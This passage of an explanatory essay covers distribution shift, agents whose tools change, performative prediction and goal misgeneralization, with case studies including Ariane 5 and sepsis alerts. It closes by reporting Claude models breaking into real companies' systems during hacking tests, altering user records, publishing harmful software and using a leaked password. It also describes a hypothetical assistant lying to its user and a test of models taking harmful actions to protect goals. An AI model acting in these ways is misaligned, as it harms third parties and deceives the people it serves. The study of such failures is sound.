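Retraining can correct for a single shift, but in a nonstationary environment, which keeps changing, the new policy also starts to go out of date. Mathematicians study the resulting losses with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) let the machines' average payouts change over time and measure the gambler's loss against an ideal player who always knows which machine is currently best.

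Let T be the number of rounds. Let V be the total change, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any machine's average payout. Besbes and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than

V^(1/3) T^(2/3),

leaving aside a constant and the number of machines.

Here is a rough derivation of the formula. Payouts are noisy, so a gambler needs about 1/ε² rounds to tell apart two machines whose averages differ by ε. Suppose the better machine is chosen again at random every 1/ε² rounds. The gambler never has time to identify it and loses about ε a round, or εT over T rounds. There are about ε²T changes of size ε, so the total change V is about ε³T. Then ε is about (V/T)^(1/3), and substituting that into εT gives the formula.

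The table applies the formula with the constant set to 1.

| Rounds (T) | Total change (V) | Total loss | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

If the total change V stays fixed, the loss per round shrinks toward zero as the gambler keeps playing. But if the payouts keep changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the loss per round does not shrink to zero. The loss per round scales with the cube root of the rate of change, so the payouts have to change eight times more slowly to halve it.

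The gambler has to decide how much to rely on old payouts. They help average out the noise, but the machines may have changed since. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, studied three ways of forgetting: starting over at regular intervals, using only recent payouts, and giving older payouts less weight. All three keep the worst-case loss to the lowest possible order of growth. Because the formula describes the worst case, a learner could do better if the changes followed a pattern, such as the seasons.

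All these results assume that the gambler sees the payout of every choice. In the proof, a strategy can use only past payouts and chance, so the payouts are the gambler's only evidence that anything has changed. Suppose two machines swap averages once, and the better one now pays 0.6 more per round. A gambler who saw no payouts and stayed with the old favourite would miss out on an average of 0.6 every round from then on, although V is only 0.6. The parcel robot gets no feedback after training, so it is in the same position.

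A system that observes outcomes may still use them poorly. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek, on a task in which they chose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. In one condition, one planet yielded gold 75% of the time and the other 25%. With the least random settings, the models chose the better planet at least 95% of the time and switched planets at most 10% of the time after finding nothing. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models still settled on one of them in at least 90% of runs.

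Such rigidity did little harm because the odds never changed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a test of Centaur, a model of human choice, in which the odds did change. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur's shift away from the first option was weak and varied widely, and in some runs it never switched. An agent that never switched would expect about 10 rewards in the second half instead of 40.

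### Agents whose tools change

Language-model agents do much of their work through tools, such as programs that search a database or send a message. Developers keep updating these tools after the agent's training ends. Some agents also store procedures, called skills, for later use. According to *SoK* (2026), a skill can start to fail "without any modification to the skill itself" when the tools or data formats around it change.

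An agent's memory can also preserve the old cue. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that a personal agent may still have the old version of a tool in its memory after an update. But deleting old memories is not always right. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt only through the text and records available to them, while their internal settings stay fixed. For these agents, a record can become misleading and then useful again if the old conditions return.

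An update can cause an AI agent to make more errors even if its original tools still do the same job. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes tests in which agents made more errors after researchers renamed fields, left outdated examples in the instructions and added irrelevant tools.

Other updates keep a tool's familiar name but change what it means, which is closer to an ecological trap. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on demonstrations of successful tool use. They then kept a tool's name but changed the description to forbid using it. The trained model's accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, while the same model without this training lost about 30. In another test, a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement. The trained model lost about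 45 points, compared with fewer than nine for the model without this training. The trained model often treated the message as a success and continued with its old plan.

The untrained model may have had less accuracy to lose. But when the researchers added examples of unexpected replies and altered names to the training, the losses in both tests shrank to about five points or less. The narrow range of the original examples seems to explain much of the problem. Models that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, adapted better in both tests, but they also failed when they had to use familiar tools in reverse order.

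*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can relearn their tools. Its 28 tools have meaningless names, so agents must discover by trial what each one does. In some tests, some names also move to different tools between tasks. The table shows the average share of five-task episodes that 15 models completed.

| Condition | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% |
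| Meaningless names | 32% |
| Meaningless names that change | 23% |
| Changing names, random failures and time limits | 3% |

Most of the fall from 93% to 23% came from the loss of meaningful names, and only nine percentage points came from the changes. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When names changed, Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode and GPT-5.4 completed none. In the hardest condition, Claude Sonnet 5 also completed none, and the best model completed a quarter of episodes.

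Agents often kept trying names that no longer worked, or searched through every tool, although they could have worked out part of the new assignment of names from what they already knew. These mistakes were visible because the wrong tool did not produce the answer the agents needed. A tool that returned a plausible but wrong answer would be harder for an agent to notice. Developers may also miss such problems before release, because most tests of tool-using agents keep the tools fixed (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *The World Won't Stay Still*).

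### When the system causes the change

A system can also change its own environment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper's example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default. The higher interest makes those borrowers more likely to default.

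Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. For every percentage point of predicted risk, the bank raises the interest enough to add half a point to the actual risk. If the model predicts a default rate of p, the actual rate is

q = 0.10 + 0.5p.

The first model learns from old loans and predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. The bank raises the interest, and 15% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After further rounds, the predicted and actual rates both approach 20%. At 20%, the prediction matches the outcome, since 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point.

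Comparing the predictions with the outcomes would show the model to be accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because the bank acted on those predictions.

Another prediction can have a lower average error than the stable point, even by the model's own measure. Suppose the bank scores each prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The average error is then q(1 − q) + (q − p)², where p is the predicted probability of default and q is the actual default rate. At the stable point, this is 0.16. If the model predicted no defaults, the error would be only 0.10, because more borrowers would repay as predicted and only 10% would default.

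Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together under certain conditions, including a limit on how strongly outcomes respond to predictions. Without such conditions, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model end up at the worst possible one.

Retraining may also never settle. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the actual risk instead of half a point, the predictions would rise with every round until they reached 100%. Outside influences can weaken this feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data that come partly from the system's own effects and partly from an outside source. If half of the bank's data came from borrowers whom its predictions did not affect, the effect of 1.2 would shrink to 0.6, and the predictions would settle.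 But if the outside source itself kept changing unpredictably, the bank, like the gambler, would be retraining on data that were already out of date.

Language models can enter the same loop when developers train them on text that earlier versions produced. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats systems that improve themselves in this way as a case of performative prediction, because each update changes the data for the next. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the loop.

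### When people are in the trap

Recommendation systems can change what their users like, which the textbook chapter *Goal Misgeneralization* gives as an example of a shift that a system causes itself. If users come to prefer material that leaves them worse off than what they would otherwise have chosen, they are in a trap, and the system may be doing exactly what its objective rewards. The bank's borrowers are also harmed, but they are not in a trap because they did not choose the higher interest.

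In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of evolutionary traps to humanity as a whole. They used surveys, seminars and workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre to draw up a list of 14 traps, including climate change, nuclear weapons and misinformation. Each trap had to begin as something useful, harm human well-being worldwide or plausibly do so in future, and have some mechanism that makes it hard to escape.

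One of the 14 traps is "technological autonomy", the risk that reliance on automation backfires because the systems do not serve human needs. The researchers judged this trap to be growing but not yet in the last of their four phases, in which escape becomes very difficult. They expect it to become hard to escape because people rarely lose a technology once they have invented it.

The list is based on the judgement of a small group of experts, who call it a first step rather than a conclusive assessment. Its criteria are also looser than Robertson and Hutto's. They allow for harm that nobody has yet observed, and they don't require evidence that people prefer automation to a better available alternative. The study therefore gives a reason to look for such a trap, but it doesn't demonstrate that one exists.

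## Goal misgeneralization: was the agent ever aligned?

The parcel robot that blocks the fire exit is an imaginary case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. Researchers had discussed the idea informally since at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure", then adopted the present name from Shah, Varma and colleagues, whose DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the idea to any system that learns.

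Langosco and colleagues define an agent trained to earn a reward R as misgeneralizing if it earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, R′. To decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal, they compare the explanation that its path was directed at some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed table of reactions. They tested this method on paths they had constructed on a grid. The estimated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location and about 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

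Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do so. They treat a goal as a task that the system's behaviour accomplishes, and do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

### Neither a faulty objective nor incompetence

A system can also do harm because its designers chose the wrong objective. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the objective as written but not as intended.

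One way to tell these failures apart is to ask how the training objective would score the new behaviour.

| Failure | Score by the training objective | Is the behaviour competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | High | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low | Yes |
| Incompetence | Low | No |

It can be hard to know what score a behavior would have received in training. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training, so the rule "give an informative answer" had worked as well as the intended one. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this one, in which case the fault lay in the feedback. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed.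 Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave it 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels had many layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

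The agent had learned from the varied layouts to cope with new obstacles, but not that the coin mattered. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent did far better at collecting them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

It is less clear whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed fewer coins than a hypothetical agent that could not see them and hit them only by accident. In Shah and colleagues' version, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, which suggests that the agent had been hitting coins by accident.

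It is also not obvious what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. It might have been trying to move right or to reach the end wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and went through and kept going right every time. But this agent had two parts, one that chose its actions and one that estimated future reward to guide the first part's training. The second part gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin, so the two parts had learned different proxies.

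A proxy can also be something that was useful in training. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

Sometimes the agent itself changes its environment. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. They trained one agent only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept collecting shields afterwards and got fewer apples than agents trained on long games. Animals that still flee after their predators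 have gone make a similar mistake.

An agent that keeps learning may correct its mistake, provided the mistake leaves it something to learn from. In another experiment, an agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. As the agent became better at cutting, it destroyed nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers made regrowth impossible once every tree was gone, the forest never came back, so learning a better policy could no longer have helped.

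### Following a misleading guide

In the most trap-like experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for each correct visit and lost points for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route after the partner left.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next, and its score fell far below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck near the top of the map. Following the partner skilfully did more harm than following it badly, as happens with a cue that no longer leads to a benefit.

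The agent's observations included the points it had just gained or lost, so it had evidence that its partner was wrong. Ideally, it would have followed its partner until the first penalty and then looked for the right order itself. Its developers had built it to study how agents learn from one another, whereas many of the other demonstrations used agents designed to fail.

### Situations that distinguish two goals

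In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward throughout training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what makes such training risky. It calls each situation a level. Let V(π, θ) be the average reward, from 0 to 1, that a policy π earns in level θ under the true goal.

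A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy π that is best for the proxy has

V(π, θ) < V(best, θ) − C,

where V(best, θ) is the most that any policy could earn in that level by the true goal. In other words, pursuing the proxy perfectly can mean falling short by more than C. For the parcel robot, a hall with the bench under the brightest lamp is non-distinguishing, and a warehouse with that lamp over the fire exit is distinguishing.

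In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Suppose a fraction α = 1% of the robot's training halls and β = 90% of the warehouses where it will work are distinguishing, and C is 0.5. A robot that always goes to the brightest lamp loses nothing in 99% of the training halls and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Engineers who accept any robot within 0.02 of the best possible score would accept this one. It may lose more than 0.5 in each distinguishing warehouse, for an average loss of more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, if training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept a policy that loses more than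 βC after the shift. They propose a training method, minimax regret, that seeks out distinguishing levels.

The theorem shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because it doesn't account for which rules a system tends to learn first. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the training levels made a large difference. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers instead varied the cheese's position around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

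If no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one, even perfect feedback does not help. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal in this case, provided the training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "is this code correct?" and "what would the engineer say?" have the same answer for every piece of training code. The answers differ later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

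### Did the fit change, or was the goal always wrong?

The parcel robot did what its owners wanted in the training halls, but it did harm in the warehouse. Its policy had not changed, so the policy must have suited the warehouse less well. On this view, alignment is a relation between an agent and an environment, and we can't say whether the robot is aligned without specifying the environment.

The turtle hatchlings fit this view, because shading the lamps is enough to stop them heading inland. Similarly, the company could make the robot useful again by hanging the brightest lamp over the packing bench.

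The Arbital article *Context disaster* makes a similar argument about AI systems that become more capable. In its example, an AI trained to make people smile can at first do so only by performing its tasks well. Once it is more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin instead. Its objective was faulty from the start, so this is not goal misgeneralization, but in both cases "the same decision system produced a new problem in the new context". Tests in the old context reveal little about behavior in the new one unless the two contexts are similar.

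One could object that the robot had the wrong goal all along, hidden by the position of the lamp, and that the move to a new setting only revealed the mistake. If someone had moved the lamp on the last day of training, the robot would have followed it. Likewise, the CoinRun agent would have run past the coin if someone had moved it as soon as training ended.

But we can call a goal wrong only if we know which goal was right, and the rewards may not determine that. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake if the researchers wanted the agent to find lines and correct if they wanted it to find yellow things, but nothing in the training favoured either goal.

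This reply shows that the rewards did not determine the goal, but not that the trained agent was undecided, because its strong preference for yellow presumably existed before anyone offered it a gem. It is unclear whether that preference amounts to a goal. The two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different proxies, and the shield collector's behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

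The two sides are partly answering different questions. The robot did what people wanted in the training halls, but even then it would have failed in some of the buildings where they meant to use it. So the objection is right that the flaw existed before the move. But no robot does well in every conceivable building, so whether a failure counts as a flaw depends on which environments are considered, as on the relational view. A company that intends to sell the robot for use elsewhere has to specify which buildings it has in mind.

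The objection is also weaker when the agent could not have seen the difference. The coin was in plain view, so an agent with the intended goal would have gone to it. But the bird cannot see which part of the wood was sprayed, so it cannot avoid that part, however well its preferences match its interests. It makes little sense to say that the bird had the wrong goal all along. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, its mistake would not count as goal misgeneralization, because it lacks the ability to do better.

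### Not knowing, or knowing and carrying on

An agent that keeps doing harm may not know that the outcome has changed, or it may know and carry on anyway. Its behaviour can look the same in both cases. One way to distinguish them is to tell the agent about the outcome or let it see the outcome. If it changes course, it lacked information, but if it carries on, it may be indifferent or may have failed to use the information.

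The agent with the misleading guide kept following it even though it could observe its own penalties. It may have observed them without understanding that the guide was wrong, so its behavior doesn't establish that it was indifferent to them. Every guide in its training had been right, so it had never needed to stop following one because of a penalty. Shah and colleagues say only that the agent could "in principle" have realized its mistake.

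Telling a system the rule in words does not always work either. Shah and colleagues instructed the language model Gopher to give the answer to an arithmetic expression once all its values were known. They also gave it ten worked examples, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for before answering. When Gopher was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It seems to have followed the pattern in the examples instead of the instruction, and this does not look like indifference to the user's wishes.

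Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduling assistant is a clearer case of indifference. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it learns to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. During the pandemic, it knows that she would rather meet by video, but it books a restaurant anyway. When she objects, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. More information would not help, because the assistant already knows what she wants and uses its knowledge to pursue a different goal.

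A newer test makes sure that the system has seen the relevant facts. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a language model has a goal, a mailbox and a set of tools, and something threatens the goal. The model can protect the goal by taking a harmful action, but the action requires identifiers that appear only in the messages explaining why it is harmful. A model that takes the action must therefore have opened those messages.

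The test has three versions. In the first, a note points out the harmful action. In the second, the model has to infer this action from the same facts, and in the third it also has to open the messages itself. Comparing the versions can help distinguish a model that fails to see the harmful option from one that sees it and declines. Some models knowingly attempted the harmful action early on, then changed course and refused. But the test gives the model its goal in the instructions, so it provides little evidence about goals that a model learns in training.

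An insect in an ecological trap seems closer to not knowing about the harm. A mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt does not see them dry out. But ordinary ignorance ends when one learns the facts, and nothing suggests that a mayfly could use them. She lays eggs in response to polarized light, regardless of whether the eggs survive. Red-necked grebes, by contrast, do respond to outcomes, since they often change ponds after a bad year.

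The mayfly most resembles the CoinRun agent, which chose each action using only the current picture. The agent could not remember earlier pictures or see its score, so it could not learn from missing a coin. Calling either of them indifferent would imply knowledge that it probably never had.

### Human evolution as evidence

Some writers on AI treat human evolution as a precedent for goal misgeneralization, because people can follow an inherited preference even when they know it no longer has the effect that made it spread. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies like these are easier to learn from. A meal is satisfying straight away, while the number of someone's descendants becomes clear only after many years.

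The usual examples are sugar and contraception. A taste for sweet things helped people find nourishing food when sugar was scarce, but it can make them ill now that sugar is cheap. Selection favoured the desire for sex largely because sex led to children, and contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

The two examples support different conclusions. Someone who becomes ill from eating too much sugar is worse off by their own standards, like an animal in an ecological trap. A couple who use contraception may be getting exactly what they want. They fail only if judged by how much they reproduce, which may never have been their goal. Their case is closer to that of an AI that does well by its learned goal while its designers don't get what they wanted.

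The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite lesson. Measured by copies of their genes, humans are an enormous success, more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical great ape species. Contraception has not changed this, although people have had devices like condoms for at least 5,000 years. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, the essay argues, earlier intelligent species that died out should have left ruins, and nobody has found any.

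Commenters on the essay replied that it uses the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, whatever happens to the population's size. One commenter imagined a gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than non-carriers but slightly reduces how many every member of the species has. The gene would spread to the whole population, even if the species then died out. By this relative measure, people who could have more children and knowingly choose not to are failing, however many humans there are.

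The essay's argument from survival is also weaker than it looks, as the essay partly concedes. Only a species that has survived can ask the question, so human survival is weak evidence of how often intelligent species fail.

A different objection is that there was never a single fixed goal for natural selection to pass on. Selection favours whichever traits help at the time, such as dark wings for moths in sooty woods and pale wings once the air is clean. It gave people many desires, including a desire to look after their children, which most parents still do devotedly. An engineer, by contrast, can keep the same objective throughout training and choose which situations the system meets. On this reading, people still have the goals that selection gave them, and a system trained for one purpose might keep to it better than people have kept to reproduction.

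The argument from evolution therefore supports the modest claim that what a process selects for can diverge from what its products pursue when conditions change. Ecological traps already support that claim with many more species and much better measurements. The human case cannot show whether AI systems will usually depart from their training objectives, or depart disastrously, because humans are a single species and their evolutionary success depends on how it is measured.

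### The evidence as of 2023 and since

Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the evidence for goal misgeneralization in AI was weak. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused real-world harm. Researchers could observe only the systems' behavior, so they could not tell which goal a system had learned, or whether it had learned one.

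Hadshar also found it hard to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. One program for diagnosing skin cancer was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues see the program as having learned to detect rulers. But a program that detects rulers is also bad at detecting cancer, and Hadshar argued that systems with such obvious failings are unlikely to be put into use.

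*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the strongest new evidence that agents learn something like goals. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Some agents had one target, and others had a second target in a later stage of training. Brown and Young then presented each agent with 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had never faced such choices in training, so they could have chosen haphazardly.

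To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If the agent's choices are coherent, the probability that it chooses object A over object B should be

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the scores. An object whose score is one point higher should win about 73% of the time. If A is one point ahead of B, and B is one point ahead of C, then A should beat C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

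The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. An agent that first learned to seek one target still valued that target's features after learning to seek another. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent learned to value the new feature less. An agent trained to find a red cross and then a black cross would therefore tend to value crosses more, and black less, than if it had never seen the red cross. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

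It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue in a given experiment. Brown and Young's agents tended to respond more to shape than colour, while Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line.

These results weaken the objection that the agents had learned nothing resembling a goal, though they too come from behaviour in toy mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used small artificial worlds, and found that standard training produced goal misgeneralization when situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals were rare. By 2026 there were reports of AI agents taking unintended actions outside such worlds, but it is rarely clear from an incident alone whether the system had learned the wrong goal, lacked information or made a mistake.

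## AI systems and software that did harm in a changed setting

Even unaltered software that does not learn can do harm in a new setting. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course at a height of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). The cause was a program that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket with a different flight path.

### Ariane 5

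Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units that measured how the rocket was pointing and moving. One supplied data to the main computer, and the other was a backup. Before each launch, an alignment program in the units worked out which way was north and which was down. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight so that engineers could restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. According to the official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

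The alignment program calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it to a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed below this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the launch sequence the number exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke apart.

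The engineers had known that seven numbers in the software could cause this kind of error, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these numbers could not get too large. For the number that depended on horizontal speed, this was true only on Ariane 4.

Engineers had designed the error-handling rule for random hardware faults, when an error in one unit is a good cue that this unit is broken and the other still works. If each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking during a flight, the chance that both break independently is one in a million. But this error came from software that both units shared, so an error in one meant an error in the other. When the units shut down, the rocket lost two working pieces of equipment. Lions and the rest of the inquiry board thought the units should have kept sending their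 best estimates.

This case resembles an ecological trap in that an unchanged rule became harmful when its surroundings changed. It was not an ecological trap, though, because the software had no alternatives to choose between. The software also broke down instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal.

The rocket's builders could have found the problem before launch. They knew the planned flight path but agreed to leave it out of the requirements for the guidance units, so nobody tested the units against it. In 1992 they also decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in full-flight simulations. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

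### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model is an AI system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived, counting at most one per patient per day.

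| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day, spread over the remaining 6,634 patients, would have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from a change in the condition of those who stayed. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day.

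Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Many may still have identified people in real danger, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

An accurate alert could still have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Staff would then have been relying on a cue that no longer indicated which treatment a patient needed. The pandemic may also have made false alarms more harmful, because staff were overworked. This raises C in the threshold formula, the harm from responding to a false alarm, so an alert has to be right more often to be worth answering. The study does not show that any patient came to harm.

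The model has problems besides the change in patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer version on 227,091 hospital stays. If one patient developed sepsis and another did not, this version scored the first higher 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system. But it still produced many alerts, few of them correct.

### Claude models on the open internet

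Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude language models before releasing them. In a typical test, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during such tests. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

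Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth in transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines three of the four in depth.

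The four incidents involved different models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not find the data in its simulated target. It came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke in, and copied and altered user records. This happened in four separate runs.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software in a public repository, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
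- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment automatically switched it off. It searched for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a system belonging to a third party.

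### What happened when researchers edited the transcripts

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mainly at fault. By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written.

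Anthropic's researchers reran the models from points shortly before or during their harmful actions, after changing some of the text the models had received or written. The table shows how often each model carried on.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the connection led to the public internet | 0% |
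| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
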